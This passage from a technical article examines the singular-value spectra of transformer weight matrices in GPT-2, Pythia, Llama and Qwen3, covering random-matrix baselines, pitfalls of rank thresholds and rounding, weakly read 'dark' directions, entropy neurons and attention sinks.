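A small ratio $\sigma_d/\sigma_1$ is only remarkable if random weights would have given a larger one. Let the entries of $M$ be independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For any fixed unit vector $v$, each of the $N$ coordinates of $Mv$ has standard deviation $s$, so $Mv$ has length about $s\sqrt{N}$. Searching over all directions for the best and worst case changes this by about $s\sqrt{d}$. The Marchenko–Pastur law makes this precise: for large matrices, the singular values fill the interval between

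$$s(\sqrt{N} - \sqrt{d}) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\sqrt{N} + \sqrt{d}).$$

The ratio of these edges doesn't depend on $s$. For GPT-2 small, if all entries had equal variance, it would be:

| Matrix | Rows | Smallest over largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix of all 12 heads | 768 | of order 1/1,000 |
| Query, key and value of one layer | 2,304 | 0.27 |
| MLP input | 3,072 | 0.33 |
| One whole layer | 5,376 | 0.45 |
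| Unembedding | 50,257 | 0.78 |
| All layers and the unembedding | 114,769 | 0.85 |

A random stack of full height reads every direction almost equally well. The table also shows that the stacking inequality gives a conservative bound. In units of $s$, the smallest singular values of one layer's attention stack and MLP input matrix are 20.3 and 27.7, so the inequality guarantees at least 34.3 for the whole layer, compared with a random baseline of 45.6.

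The square matrix needs separate treatment because its lower edge is zero. Its 768 singular values are spread between zero and the largest, so the average gap between neighbours is 1/768 of the largest, and the smallest is typically no more than about one gap above zero. For Gaussian entries, the limiting distribution is

$$P\Bigl(\sigma_{\min} \le \frac{ts}{\sqrt{n}}\Bigr) \to 1 - e^{-t - t^2/2},$$

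where $n$ is the width. At $n = 768$, this gives a median ratio of about 1/2,800. GPT-2 small has 36 square attention matrices, counting query, key and value separately in each layer, and the smallest ratio among 36 random ones would typically be about 1/80,000.

A single query matrix can therefore look nearly rank-deficient by chance. A ratio of 1/100 would be unremarkable for it, but far below the baseline of 1/3 for an MLP input matrix. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, draw the same distinction. At the start of training, a square matrix has many singular values near zero, while a non-square one has none. They fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to each matrix of three trained models, using the variance of that matrix's own entries, and treat singular values outside the law's edges as a sign of what the model has learned. By that standard, a very faint direction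 needs an explanation if it is in an MLP input matrix, but may be left over from initialisation if it is in a query matrix.

### The threshold trap

Most people who check a matrix's rank call a library function, which has to choose a threshold. NumPy's *linalg.matrix_rank*, from the standard numerical library for Python, counts the singular values above

$$\sigma_1 \times \max(N, d) \times \epsilon,$$

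where $\epsilon$ is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format that holds the singular values. This is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ in single precision (32 bits, or float32) and $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ in double precision (64 bits, or float64).

This threshold is harmless for a matrix with a few hundred rows, but it grows with the number of rows, and the stacks here are very tall. In single precision, it is 0.6% of the largest singular value for GPT-2 small's unembedding and 1.4% for the full stack. In double precision, both fractions are of order $10^{-11}$. Suppose a matrix the size of the full stack has 767 singular values equal to 1 and one equal to 100. The single-precision threshold is then 1.37, so NumPy's function returns a rank of 1. In double precision, it returns the correct rank, 768.

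An outlier like this can arise easily in a tall matrix. If all $N = 114{,}769$ rows share a component $\mu$, the stack stretches the direction of $\mu$ by about $\sqrt{N}\,\lVert\mu\rVert$, or 339 times the length of $\mu$. If the rest of the stack were random, the outlier would have to be about 62 times as large as the next singular value before the default threshold reached the smallest one. In a trained stack where the ratio of the smallest to the largest singular value is already lower without the outlier, a smaller outlier would be enough.

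Square matrices can fail the test without any outlier. For a 768 × 768 matrix, NumPy's default threshold in single precision is $9.2 \times 10^{-5}$ of the largest singular value. According to the limiting distribution above, about 14% of random Gaussian matrices of this size have a smallest singular value below this threshold and are classified as rank-deficient.

Lowering the threshold risks the opposite error, which is reporting full rank for a matrix with an obvious null vector. NumPy's earlier default left out the factor $\max(N, d)$. Brett (2012), in *Matrix rank default tolerance*, tested it on random 40 × 10 matrices whose first column was the sum of the second and third, and the function returned full rank about 8% of the time. NumPy's current documentation also describes an alternative threshold based on expected rounding error, $\sigma_1 \times \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\sqrt{N + d +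 1}$. For the full stack, this is almost 700 times smaller than the default.

The default threshold is meant to cover errors in computing the singular values, and the documentation recommends a different one if the data have larger errors. For transformer weights, the simplest remedy is to convert them to double precision before computing anything. The conversion is exact, and afterwards one can look for a gap in the singular values instead of relying on a single count of those above a threshold.

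Double precision matters even more when using the sum of Gram matrices instead of the stack. The sum's eigenvalues are the squares of the stack's singular values, and rounding disturbs them by about $\epsilon\sigma_1^2$. This hides any singular value below about $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sigma_1$, which is $\sigma_1/2{,}900$ in single precision and $1.5 \times 10^{-8}\sigma_1$ in double.

### The floor that rounding leaves

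Converting to double precision can't undo the rounding from saving the weights in 16 bits. Let $E$ be the matrix of rounding errors. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value moves by more than $\lVert E \rVert$, so those far above this norm hardly change, while those below it can change completely and usually increase.

*Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen, 2023) demonstrates this on synthetic matrices with 4,096 rows and 256 columns. In one test, 255 singular values lay between 0.1 and 10, and the smallest was 0.001. Conversion to half precision raised the smallest to 0.004. In another test, 28 singular values lay between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the rest lay between 1 and 100. Conversion raised the smallest to 0.008.

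They rise because rounding errors behave much like independent noise. If $Mv = 0$, then $(M + E)v = Ev$, a noise vector with $N$ coordinates and length about $\delta\sqrt{N}$, where $\delta$ is the typical rounding error of an entry. A vector near $v$ could be mapped to a much shorter vector only if the columns of $M$ could cancel the noise. But when $N$ is much larger than $d$, nearly all of the noise vector lies outside the $d$-dimensional space that the columns span.

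Half precision keeps 11 significant bits, so $\delta$ is roughly $2 \times 10^{-4}$ times the typical size $s$ of an entry. The matrix stretches an ordinary direction by about $s\sqrt{N}$. If the matrix is tall, then after rounding it stretches a direction that was exactly null by roughly 1/5,000 of that amount. The bfloat16 format keeps only 8 significant bits, which raises the fraction to about 1/650. A measured singular value near this rounding floor is compatible with an exact null direction in the unrounded weights, but one far above $\lVert E \rVert$ is not.

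The proofs cover stochastic rounding, which rounds each entry up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average error is zero. Dexter, Boutsikas and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices*, showed that it keeps the smallest singular value away from zero with high probability, even if the original matrix has a kernel. Their theorem needs extremely thin matrices, with at most about 16 columns for a million rows. Ma, Yu and Drineas (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values*, extended it to matrices whose number of columns is up to a fixed fraction of the number of rows. Their bound is

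$$\sigma_{\min} \gtrsim \rho\sqrt{N\nu},$$

up to lower-order terms, where $\rho$ is the spacing of the representable numbers and $\nu$ measures how much randomness the rounding introduces in the column with the least. They also proved that the rounding lifts whole clusters of small singular values, so several null directions would all rise together.

Ordinary conversion rounds to the nearest representable number, so these theorems don't apply to it. Dexter and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If every entry of a two-column matrix is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the only available values are 0 and 1, rounding all halves up leaves two identical columns. Even stochastic rounding leaves a matrix unchanged, kernel included, when every entry is already representable. For example, a column of zeros stays zero. The floor is therefore a good guide for null directions that mix many coordinates, but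 pruning or a zero gain could leave an exact null direction along an axis, which storage in any format would preserve.

### Folding and the choice of scale

The order of folding and rounding affects the smallest measured singular value. If one converts GPT-2's stored weights to double precision and then folds in LayerNorm's mean subtraction, the mean direction has a singular value about $10^{-16}$ times the largest, clearly separate from the other 767. Saving the folded matrices in half precision before measuring them would raise that value to the level of the rounding error. In either case, the smallest singular value of a folded LayerNorm model only reflects the mean direction, so the informative one is the 767th.

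The gains also change the spectrum, because they multiply the columns of the matrix. Golub and colleagues warn that shrinking a column can produce an arbitrarily small singular value. In their regression problems, a column's scale often depends on the choice of units, but a transformer's gains are part of what it computes, so one should include them. Even with the gains included, a singular value measures the response to a unit-length change in the normalised stream. A coordinate with a small gain may carry unusually large values and so matter more than the singular value suggests.

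As noted earlier, a single zero gain in a LayerNorm model adds no null direction, but it comes close. A zero gain deletes one row of $P$. Since $P$ is symmetric, this has the same effect on the singular values as deleting a column, the case that Golub and colleagues work out. Apart from the zero for the mean direction, the smallest singular value is then $1/\sqrt{d}$. At width 768, the read-in matrix therefore still receives 3.6% of a change in whichever of the other directions the normalisation shrinks most.

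Finally, the stack's singular values depend on the relative scale of its parts. In the 2 × 2 example, the two matrices together read both directions equally well. If we multiply the second by 0.01, the first dominates and the ratio of smallest to largest singular value drops from 1 to 0.1, though the kernel is still trivial. Some of this scaling is arbitrary even within a fixed model, because the same head can be written with different query and key matrices.

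Golub and colleagues suggest scaling a matrix so that the errors in its entries are as nearly equal as possible. A singular value smaller than the error then marks a direction that could be null. In floating-point weights, the rounding error of an entry is roughly proportional to its size, so their rule amounts to dividing each read-in matrix by the root mean square of its entries before stacking. This also gives the matrices equal entry variance, which is an assumption behind the Marchenko–Pastur ratios for the stack. However, the unembedding then contributes 44% of the stack's total squared weight because it has 50,257 rows, so the matrices are also worth measuring separately.

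## Singular values measured in GPT-2 and Pythia

After the last layer, the stacked matrix is just the unembedding. Researchers have measured its singular values in several models, so we know how close any direction there comes to being null. For earlier sites, published measurements cover only one read-in matrix at a time.

### The unembedding of GPT-2 small

Stolfo and colleagues wanted to explain why some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. They suspected that these neurons write to a part of the residual stream that the unembedding barely reads, so they computed the unembedding's singular values. The values drop sharply to near zero around index 755 of 768. Stolfo and colleagues treat the last 12 directions as an effective null space.

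In a random matrix of this shape whose entries all had equal variance, the smallest singular value would be 78% of the largest. The initial random weights therefore can't explain the drop. The drop also makes the numerical rank meaningful, since a range of thresholds would give a rank of about 756.

Some of the twelve directions may come from preprocessing. Stolfo and colleagues subtract the average row of the unembedding from every row, which removes the shift shared by all logits. They also fold LayerNorm into the weights. Their appendix describes the mean subtraction in this folding step only for the MLP input matrices, but the main text says they folded LayerNorm into the unembedding too. If they did this in the same way, the mean direction is one of the twelve, and its singular value is zero up to rounding. This seems likely, but it is an inference.

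Together, these two steps can account for at most two of the twelve. Let $W$ be the unembedding with LayerNorm's gains folded in, and let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts the average row. Then

$$W = CW + (I - C)W,$$

and the second term has rank one. By Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix of rank one shifts the ordered list of singular values by at most one place, so $\sigma_{i+1}(W) \le \sigma_i(CW)$. The same argument applies to the matrix $P$ that subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, and together they give

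$$\sigma_{i+2}(W) \le \sigma_i(CWP).$$

If the last twelve singular values of $CWP$ are near zero, then at least the last ten of $W$ are too. GPT-2 small therefore has at least ten directions that its gain-scaled unembedding barely reads, for reasons unrelated to centring.

### The unembeddings of Pythia, Llama and Qwen3

Xu measured the singular values of the unembeddings of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Xu first removed the shared logit shift and, in LayerNorm models, the mean direction, then built the Gram matrix in double precision by adding up blocks of vocabulary rows. The singular values are the square roots of that matrix's eigenvalues.

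Xu sorted the directions by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. The bottom band holds the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which is 26 directions in the smallest Pythia model and 205 in the largest. In every model, the largest singular value in this band is within 0.3% of the next one above it, so no gap separates the band from the rest of the spectrum. The mean squared singular value in the band is 0.31 to 0.41 times the mean over all directions. Taking square roots, the unembedding stretches a typical direction in the bottom band 56% to 64% as much as a typical direction overall.

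Random matrices of the same shapes would have flatter spectra than Pythia's unembeddings. The Marchenko–Pastur law puts the mean square of their bottom 5% of singular values at about 0.83 of the average for a width of 512 and about 0.55 for a width of 4,096. So Pythia's unembedding reads some directions more weakly than a random matrix would, but far more strongly than GPT-2 small's unembedding reads its twelve weakest directions.

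| Model | Directions measured | Small end of the unembedding's spectrum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | sharp drop to near zero around index 755 | Stolfo and colleagues |
| Pythia, seven models | 511 to 4,095 | smooth decline, no value near zero | Xu |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | smooth decline, no value near zero | Xu |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | three values near zero | Xu |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | two values near zero | Xu |

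Xu calls a singular value "near zero" if it is below 0.05 times the median of the bottom band. No Pythia model has such a value, so the smallest singular value in each is at least roughly 3% of the root mean square. It is probably much higher, because the singular values decline smoothly, but even 3% rules out an exact null direction. The joint kernel after the last layer of these Pythia models therefore contains only the mean direction, and by the chain of inclusions the same holds at every earlier site.

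In Qwen3, the near-zero values come from the final RMSNorm, where Xu traces them to a few coordinates with gains close to zero. These directions contain much of the stream's variation. Xu replaced each text's component in the bottom band with an average value and measured the squared length of the change. In Qwen3-8B, these directions accounted for 43% of it, though they are 2 of the band's 205. In Qwen3-1.7B, 3 of 102 directions accounted for 38%.

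Stolfo and colleagues also studied Pythia's 410-million and one-billion-parameter models, but for these they defined the null space as the bottom 1% of singular directions, which exists for any matrix. Xu's smooth spectra for Pythia suggest that no gap separates this 1% from the directions just above it, so the term "null space" is much looser for these models than for GPT-2 small.

### Why GPT-2 and Pythia might differ

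Nobody has established why GPT-2 small has this gap and Pythia doesn't. Only one of at least three possible explanations has any experimental support.

Stolfo and colleagues propose dropout as an explanation. This training technique sets randomly chosen values to zero at each step, which favors storing information redundantly because any one copy may be lost. They compared two versions of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values in its unembedding, and the difference was larger for about the ten smallest. GPT-2 small, which has the same width, has a similar number of faint directions, at ten or more.

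The experiment is good evidence that dropout can shrink the smallest singular values, but it compares only one pair of models. It explains the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia only if OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout and EleutherAI trained the standard Pythia models without it. The mechanism Stolfo and colleagues propose also needs a small correction. They expect redundancy to appear as linear dependence among the rows of the unembedding, but 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions are always linearly dependent. A null direction requires dependence among the columns, or equivalently that all rows lie in a common hyperplane through the origin.

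A second, conjectural explanation is that some of GPT-2's final LayerNorm gains are close to zero, as in Qwen3. Since $k$ zero gains give a LayerNorm model a kernel of $k$ dimensions, including the mean direction, twelve near-zero singular values would require about twelve near-zero gains. Computing the spectrum with and without the gains would easily test this. If the gains are responsible, the faint directions should also lie close to the corresponding coordinate axes.

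The third possibility is also conjecture. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the token embeddings barely extend along any direction that the unembedding barely reads. If training favours keeping position information separate from token identity, it would push the token embeddings out of the directions that the position vectors use, and the unembedding would then stop reading those directions too. Pythia would have no such pressure, because it encodes position by rotating queries and keys and has a separate unembedding. Measuring how much of the position vectors' length lies in the twelve faint directions would test this.

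In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several trained language models and trained new output matrices of limited rank on top of them, using about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, is already below that level, and its unembedding makes almost no use of twelve of its dimensions. The resulting loss in performance is probably small, but it would be odd for training to lead to it without some benefit. Stolfo and colleagues think the benefit is control over the model's confidence.

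### How Pythia's output matrix changes during training

EleutherAI published the weights of the Pythia models at many points in training, so one can track how their singular values change. Godey and colleagues did this for the unembedding matrix. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the singular values become more and more equal until they are nearly uniform. Then one abruptly becomes large relative to all the others. In the larger models, the singular values are more stable and show no clear trend.

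The change in the small models roughly coincides with a drop in performance late in training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the perplexity of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model rose from 24.6 at the best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end of training.

At first sight, a spectrum in which almost every value is small compared to the largest seems to be approaching a null space. But Godey and colleagues divide all singular values by the largest one, so when the largest grows, the others appear to shrink even if they haven't changed. Their summary measure has the same limitation. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the normalised singular values and a uniform distribution. For $q$ singular values with normalised sizes $p_i$, this equals

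$$\ln q + \sum_i p_i \ln p_i = \ln\frac{q}{\operatorname{erank}(W)},$$

so it contains the same information as the effective rank. In the earlier comparison of two matrices with 768 columns, the one with a single large singular value of 100 and no kernel would score about 0.41. The one with a null direction would score 0.001, which is almost perfectly uniform.

Part of the spike may also have no effect on the model's predictions. If all rows of the unembedding share a large component, the matrix has one large singular value, but this component shifts all logits equally, which does not change the softmax output. Xu removes the shared component by centring, whereas Godey and colleagues analysed the output layer's weights directly. They suspect that the dominant components reflect token frequency, and such a component would partly survive centring. In any case, Xu found no near-zero singular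 values in the final checkpoints, which for the smallest Pythia models come after the abrupt change, so the change did not leave a null direction in the unembedding.

### Query, key, value and MLP input matrices

The best evidence about the matrices inside the layers comes from Staats and colleagues, who compared the singular values of three models with the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random weights. The models were Pythia's 410-million-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. In all three, the query, key and value matrices have singular values well above the predicted range. The result for the smallest singular values depends on the shape of the matrix.

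In Pythia, the query, key and value matrices are square, so they could have a singular value near zero even if their entries were random. The MLP input matrix has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. If its entries were random with standard deviation $s$, all its singular values would lie between about $32s$ and $96s$. Staats and colleagues found singular values both below and above this range, so Pythia's MLPs read some directions more weakly than a random matrix would read any direction. The MLP input matrices of BERT and Llama also have unusually small singular values, as does Llama's gate matrix.

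Llama's key and value matrices also have small outliers. Llama-3.1-8B shares each key and value head among four query heads, so each of these matrices has only 1,024 rows for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Each matrix therefore has a kernel of at least 3,072 dimensions, where every direction is exactly null, and its small outliers correspond instead to the weakest of the 1,024 directions it reads.

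Staats and colleagues fit the law using a variance that includes the large outliers, which probably makes the smallest singular values look somewhat more unusual than they are. If the outliers account for 30% of the squared weight and the rest of the matrix is random, the fitted edges are about 20% too high, and some of the purely random values fall below the lower edge.

A second measurement suggests that the small outliers are nevertheless learned. Staats and colleagues computed the overlap between each singular direction of a matrix and the eigenvectors of its inputs' covariance matrix, taking the largest cosine with any eigenvector. This overlap would be about 0.13 for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions. In an MLP input matrix of BERT, it exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and the smallest singular values and was considerably lower in between. The corresponding matrix in Pythia shows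 the same pattern. The overlap for its largest singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while the overlap for the smallest developed mostly late in training.

This overlap measure doesn't distinguish between two reasons for a small singular value. The inputs may vary strongly along the direction, in which case the matrix suppresses a large signal, as with the massive activations that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied. Or the inputs may hardly vary along it, so that the matrix had little to learn there and weight decay may have shrunk its weights. In both cases, the singular direction would line up with an eigenvector of the covariance. Separating the two cases in Pythia would require the eigenvalue of each matching eigenvector.

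### Removing small singular values

Staats and colleagues tested whether it does Pythia much harm when a matrix stops reading a direction that it barely read before. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on a collection of books.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values was very damaging for every type of matrix. For query, key and value matrices, the damage then declined steadily as the removed values got smaller. For MLP input matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. Removing the smallest tenth gives every MLP input matrix an exact kernel of about 102 dimensions, but the kernels differ between layers because each layer has different singular directions. The result therefore shows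 that individual MLPs depend on directions they read weakly, but it doesn't test a null direction that all later matrices share.

Staats and colleagues make the comparison more directly in the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper. They report that removing the singular values above or below the range predicted for a random matrix raises perplexity far more than removing values within that range.

They also fine-tuned BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, while removing them afterwards lowered it severely. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning could also have compensated for the damage from the early removal, whereas no training followed the late removal. The Pythia results also count against the strongest form of the conclusion,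 since the smallest MLP singular values mattered there without any fine-tuning.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky et al., 2026) surveyed the attention matrices of 11 models, but not GPT-2 or Pythia. It counted singular values above the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law as outliers and estimated the variance from the median squared singular value. For a square random matrix, this estimate is only about a third of the true variance. If the paper used the standard formula for the edge, about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers. It found 34% in the value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, so most of those outliers may not reflect anything the model learned.

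Dewage and colleagues' removal experiment on LLaMA-3-8B is more informative. They set about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each value matrix to zero, choosing at random from those below their threshold. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The attention output matrices lost far more singular values in a similar test, but accuracy fell by only about 5 points. Evidently, the model depends on the parts of the value matrices' spectrum below the threshold. But the removed values came from the middle of the spectrum as well as from its small end, so the experiment doesn't show how much the directions with the smallest singular values matter.

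### The complete stack

No one seems to have published the spectrum of the complete stack for GPT-2, Pythia or any other transformer. Measurements of single matrices still give lower bounds on the stack's singular values, because the stack stretches every direction at least as much as each matrix in it does.

For Pythia, the unembedding alone gives a lower bound. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 7,168 rows each, plus 50,304 rows in the unembedding. With all matrices scaled to the same root mean square entry, as the previous section suggested, the unembedding accounts for 23% of the stack's squared weight. By Xu's figures, its mean squared stretch over the 51 directions in the bottom band is at least 0.31 times its mean over all directions. So even if every other matrix sent these directions to zero, the whole stack would stretch them by about 26% of its typical amount.

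The MLP input matrices provide a second bound. Suppose the smallest singular value of each is $16s$, half the random prediction, and all 24 matrices are weakest in the same direction. Together they would still stretch that direction by $16s\sqrt{24} \approx 78s$, which is 17% of the stack's typical stretch of $472s$. The factor of one half is assumed, because Staats and colleagues show the small outliers only in plots, but a shared near-null direction would require much smaller singular values or a more extreme coincidence.

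In GPT-2 small, the unembedding barely reads its faint directions, so how close they are to null depends on the layers before it. After layer 12, only the unembedding remains in the stack, and these directions are as close to null as it makes them. One layer earlier, the stack also includes the matrices of layer 12. The table shows how strongly the stack would read the faint directions if the unembedding contributed nothing and all other matrices read them with average strength.

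| Site in GPT-2 small | Rows besides the unembedding | Stretch relative to a typical direction |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 12 | 0 | near 0 |
| After layer 11 | 5,376 | 31% |
| After layer 6 | 32,256 | 63% |
| Before layer 1 | 64,512 | 75% |

The percentages assume average strength, which may be wrong. They are lower if the earlier layers also read weakly from these directions. Except for the mean direction, they can't be exactly zero before the last MLP, because the MLP input matrices have full rank, but how close they come to zero has to be measured.

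The measurement would be cheap. Stolfo and colleagues did their analysis of the weights on a laptop, and the complete stack of GPT-2 small needs little more:

1. Convert the stored weights to double precision and fold each LayerNorm's gains and mean subtraction into the matrices that follow it.
2. Divide each matrix by the root mean square of its entries and compute its Gram matrix.
3. Start with the unembedding's Gram matrix and add those of layer 12, then layer 11, and so on back to layer 1. After each layer, remove the mean direction and compute the stack's remaining 767 singular values from the sum.
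4. For the faintest directions at each site, record how much each matrix contributes to the total.

The Marchenko–Pastur law is a poor baseline for the result because the individual matrices are already known to deviate from it. A better control would keep each matrix's singular values but randomly and independently rotate its singular directions within the 767 dimensions. This removes any alignment between the directions that different matrices read weakly. If the real stack's smallest singular value is close to that of the rotated stacks, the matrices' weak directions are unrelated and the stack has no shared faint direction. A much smaller value would mean that training has made many matrices read the same direction weakly. Repeating the calculation on Pythia's intermediate checkpoints would show when this alignment arises, and running it on the two versions with and without dropout would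 show whether the effect that Stolfo and colleagues found extends beyond the unembedding.

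## What weakly read directions do in trained models

A direction with a small singular value in one matrix can still affect the model's output, because it also changes the normalisation's divisor, other matrices read it strongly, or the residual stream carries very large values along it. At the unembedding, even a small change in the logits can matter if it falls on the leading candidates for the next token.

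### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have large output weights (the fixed vector along which a neuron writes) that hardly change the logits directly. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training would probably have shrunk these weights if they had no use. Earlier researchers named the neurons entropy neurons because changing their activations strongly affects the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens.

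Stolfo and colleagues found that six such neurons write almost entirely into the twelve directions that GPT-2 small's unembedding barely reads. This lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all logits together and the model becomes less confident. Writing along the mean direction could not have this effect, because LayerNorm removes that component before computing the length. Stolfo and colleagues subtracted that component from the output weights before measuring their overlap with the twelve directions, so the overlap must come from the other weakly read directions.

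To test this mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar{n}_i$, which changes the final stream vector to

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of output weights. They then compared the neuron's total effect with its direct effect, for which LayerNorm's divisor keeps its old value. Both are average absolute changes in the loss, measured over 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

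The quantity $1 - \text{direct}/\text{total}$ summarises how much of a neuron's effect depends on the divisor. For entropy neurons it was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but 30% to 40% in Pythia and Google's Gemma 2B. It can fall outside the range 0% to 100% when the two routes oppose each other, so it isn't strictly a share. If the direct route raised the loss by 1 and the divisor lowered it by 0.5, the total effect would be 0.5 and the formula would give −100%.

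The lower figure for Pythia fits the spectra in the previous section. Pythia's unembedding has no near-null directions, so a neuron that writes into the unembedding's weakest directions still changes the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the variation, but their only test of this was the dropout comparison.

Removing the normalisation gives a more direct test. Xu reports that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm and found that ablating the entropy neurons then no longer changed the loss. This is strong evidence that the neurons act through LayerNorm's divisor.

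One of the six neurons is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes GPT-2 small very confident during the second copy. When they prevented the neuron from exceeding its average activation in the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions. The neuron therefore keeps the model from becoming too confident. This raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Three attention heads that detect repetition help activate the neuron, since its activation dropped when the researchers forced these heads to attend to the first token instead.

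GPT-2 small thus adjusts its confidence through the directions its unembedding reads most weakly, and this weak reading makes them suitable for the purpose. The experiments cover only neurons in the last layer, whose output only the unembedding can read.

### Dark directions and attention sinks

At earlier sites, many other matrices read the stream before the unembedding does. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the weakest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions at these sites in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model has 256 of these directions, which Cancedda calls "dark" by analogy with dark matter, in a stream of width 5,120. The experiments pointed to a main use for this subspace other than the one first guessed, which was to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

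An attention head's weights must add up to one, so the head still has to attend somewhere when no token is relevant. Trained models often direct this surplus attention to the first token, which becomes an attention sink. This is harmless only if the head copies almost nothing from that token.

Cancedda deleted parts of the stream, or of what one MLP writes to it, and measured the average loss on 405 English prompts totaling 13,268 tokens. Each deletion began with the dark directions, which the unembedding reads most weakly. For one early MLP in the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss remained high until even the darkest 5% of directions were kept, which suggests that dark directions carry more than noise. This MLP adds a very long vector, almost all of it dark, to the stream at the first token. The vector stays there until the last few layers, where attention and the MLPs erase it.

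Two further tests show that the damage comes mainly from the first token:

- In one test, Cancedda exchanged the deleted components between prompts, matching them by position. LLaMA 2 starts every text with the same special token, and nothing precedes it, so its stream is the same for all prompts and the exchange left it intact. The loss then showed no sudden drop when the dark directions were spared.
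- In the other test, the filter acted on the first token only, and the sudden drop returned.

The keys at the first token have to attract queries, so the key matrices must respond to the dark vector. The value matrices, followed by the heads' output matrices, respond very little, and Cancedda found that in every head this combination maps the first token's stream to a much shorter vector than it does for other tokens. The sink therefore depends on the keys reading a direction that the values and the unembedding barely respond to. The key rows alone would keep such a direction away from the kernel of the stacked matrix.

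Some other tokens seem to work the same way. Cancedda found that tokens received steadily high attention from later positions in 12,236 of 404,748 token-layer combinations. From about layer 13 onwards, these tokens had unusually large dark components, and their keys resembled the first token's. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model uses the same directions to create additional sinks.

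How strongly the unembedding reads a direction also poorly predicts how much the middle layers need it. After layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, Cancedda kept the dark 5% and deleted the 25% of directions ranked just above it. The average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The experiments cover only one family of models without instruction tuning and use small text samples, though a test on code gave similar results.

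### Dark directions and the use of context

If attention sinks were the only use of the dark subspace, altering it at every token after the first should do little harm. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested this in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving the first token's stream unchanged in every experiment.

In the first experiment, Kuleshova and colleagues built 128 sequences, each consisting of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. They exchanged the dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers and restored each vector's original length. As a control, they exchanged components in a subspace from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, sized so that the exchange increased loss on ordinary text by the same amount. In Qwen3-8B, the dark exchange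 reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero over a wide range of early and middle layers, while the control left it largely intact. The effect in Llama was smaller but still exceeded the control's.

Kuleshova and colleagues then compared questions that require using a passage with questions that require only recall. In NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the passage contradicts a well-known fact, and the correct response is to follow the passage. The three recall tests consist of yes-or-no questions without a passage. This time, they shuffled the dark components among the positions of each text in layers 20 to 23. The table shows how often the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the alternative.

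| Test | Qwen3-8B unchanged | Middle shuffled | Dark shuffled | Llama unchanged | Middle shuffled | Dark shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 88% | 81% | 22% | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 98% | 99% | 54% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Cities (recall) | 100% | 83% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports (recall) | 95% | 81% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Celebrity (recall) | 96% | 80% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

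In Qwen3-8B, the dark shuffle damaged the use of context but hardly affected recall, while the control did roughly the opposite. The effects in Llama were similar but much weaker, especially on ConflictQA. Strengthening the dark component made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the gain peaked at a mild setting and then declined.

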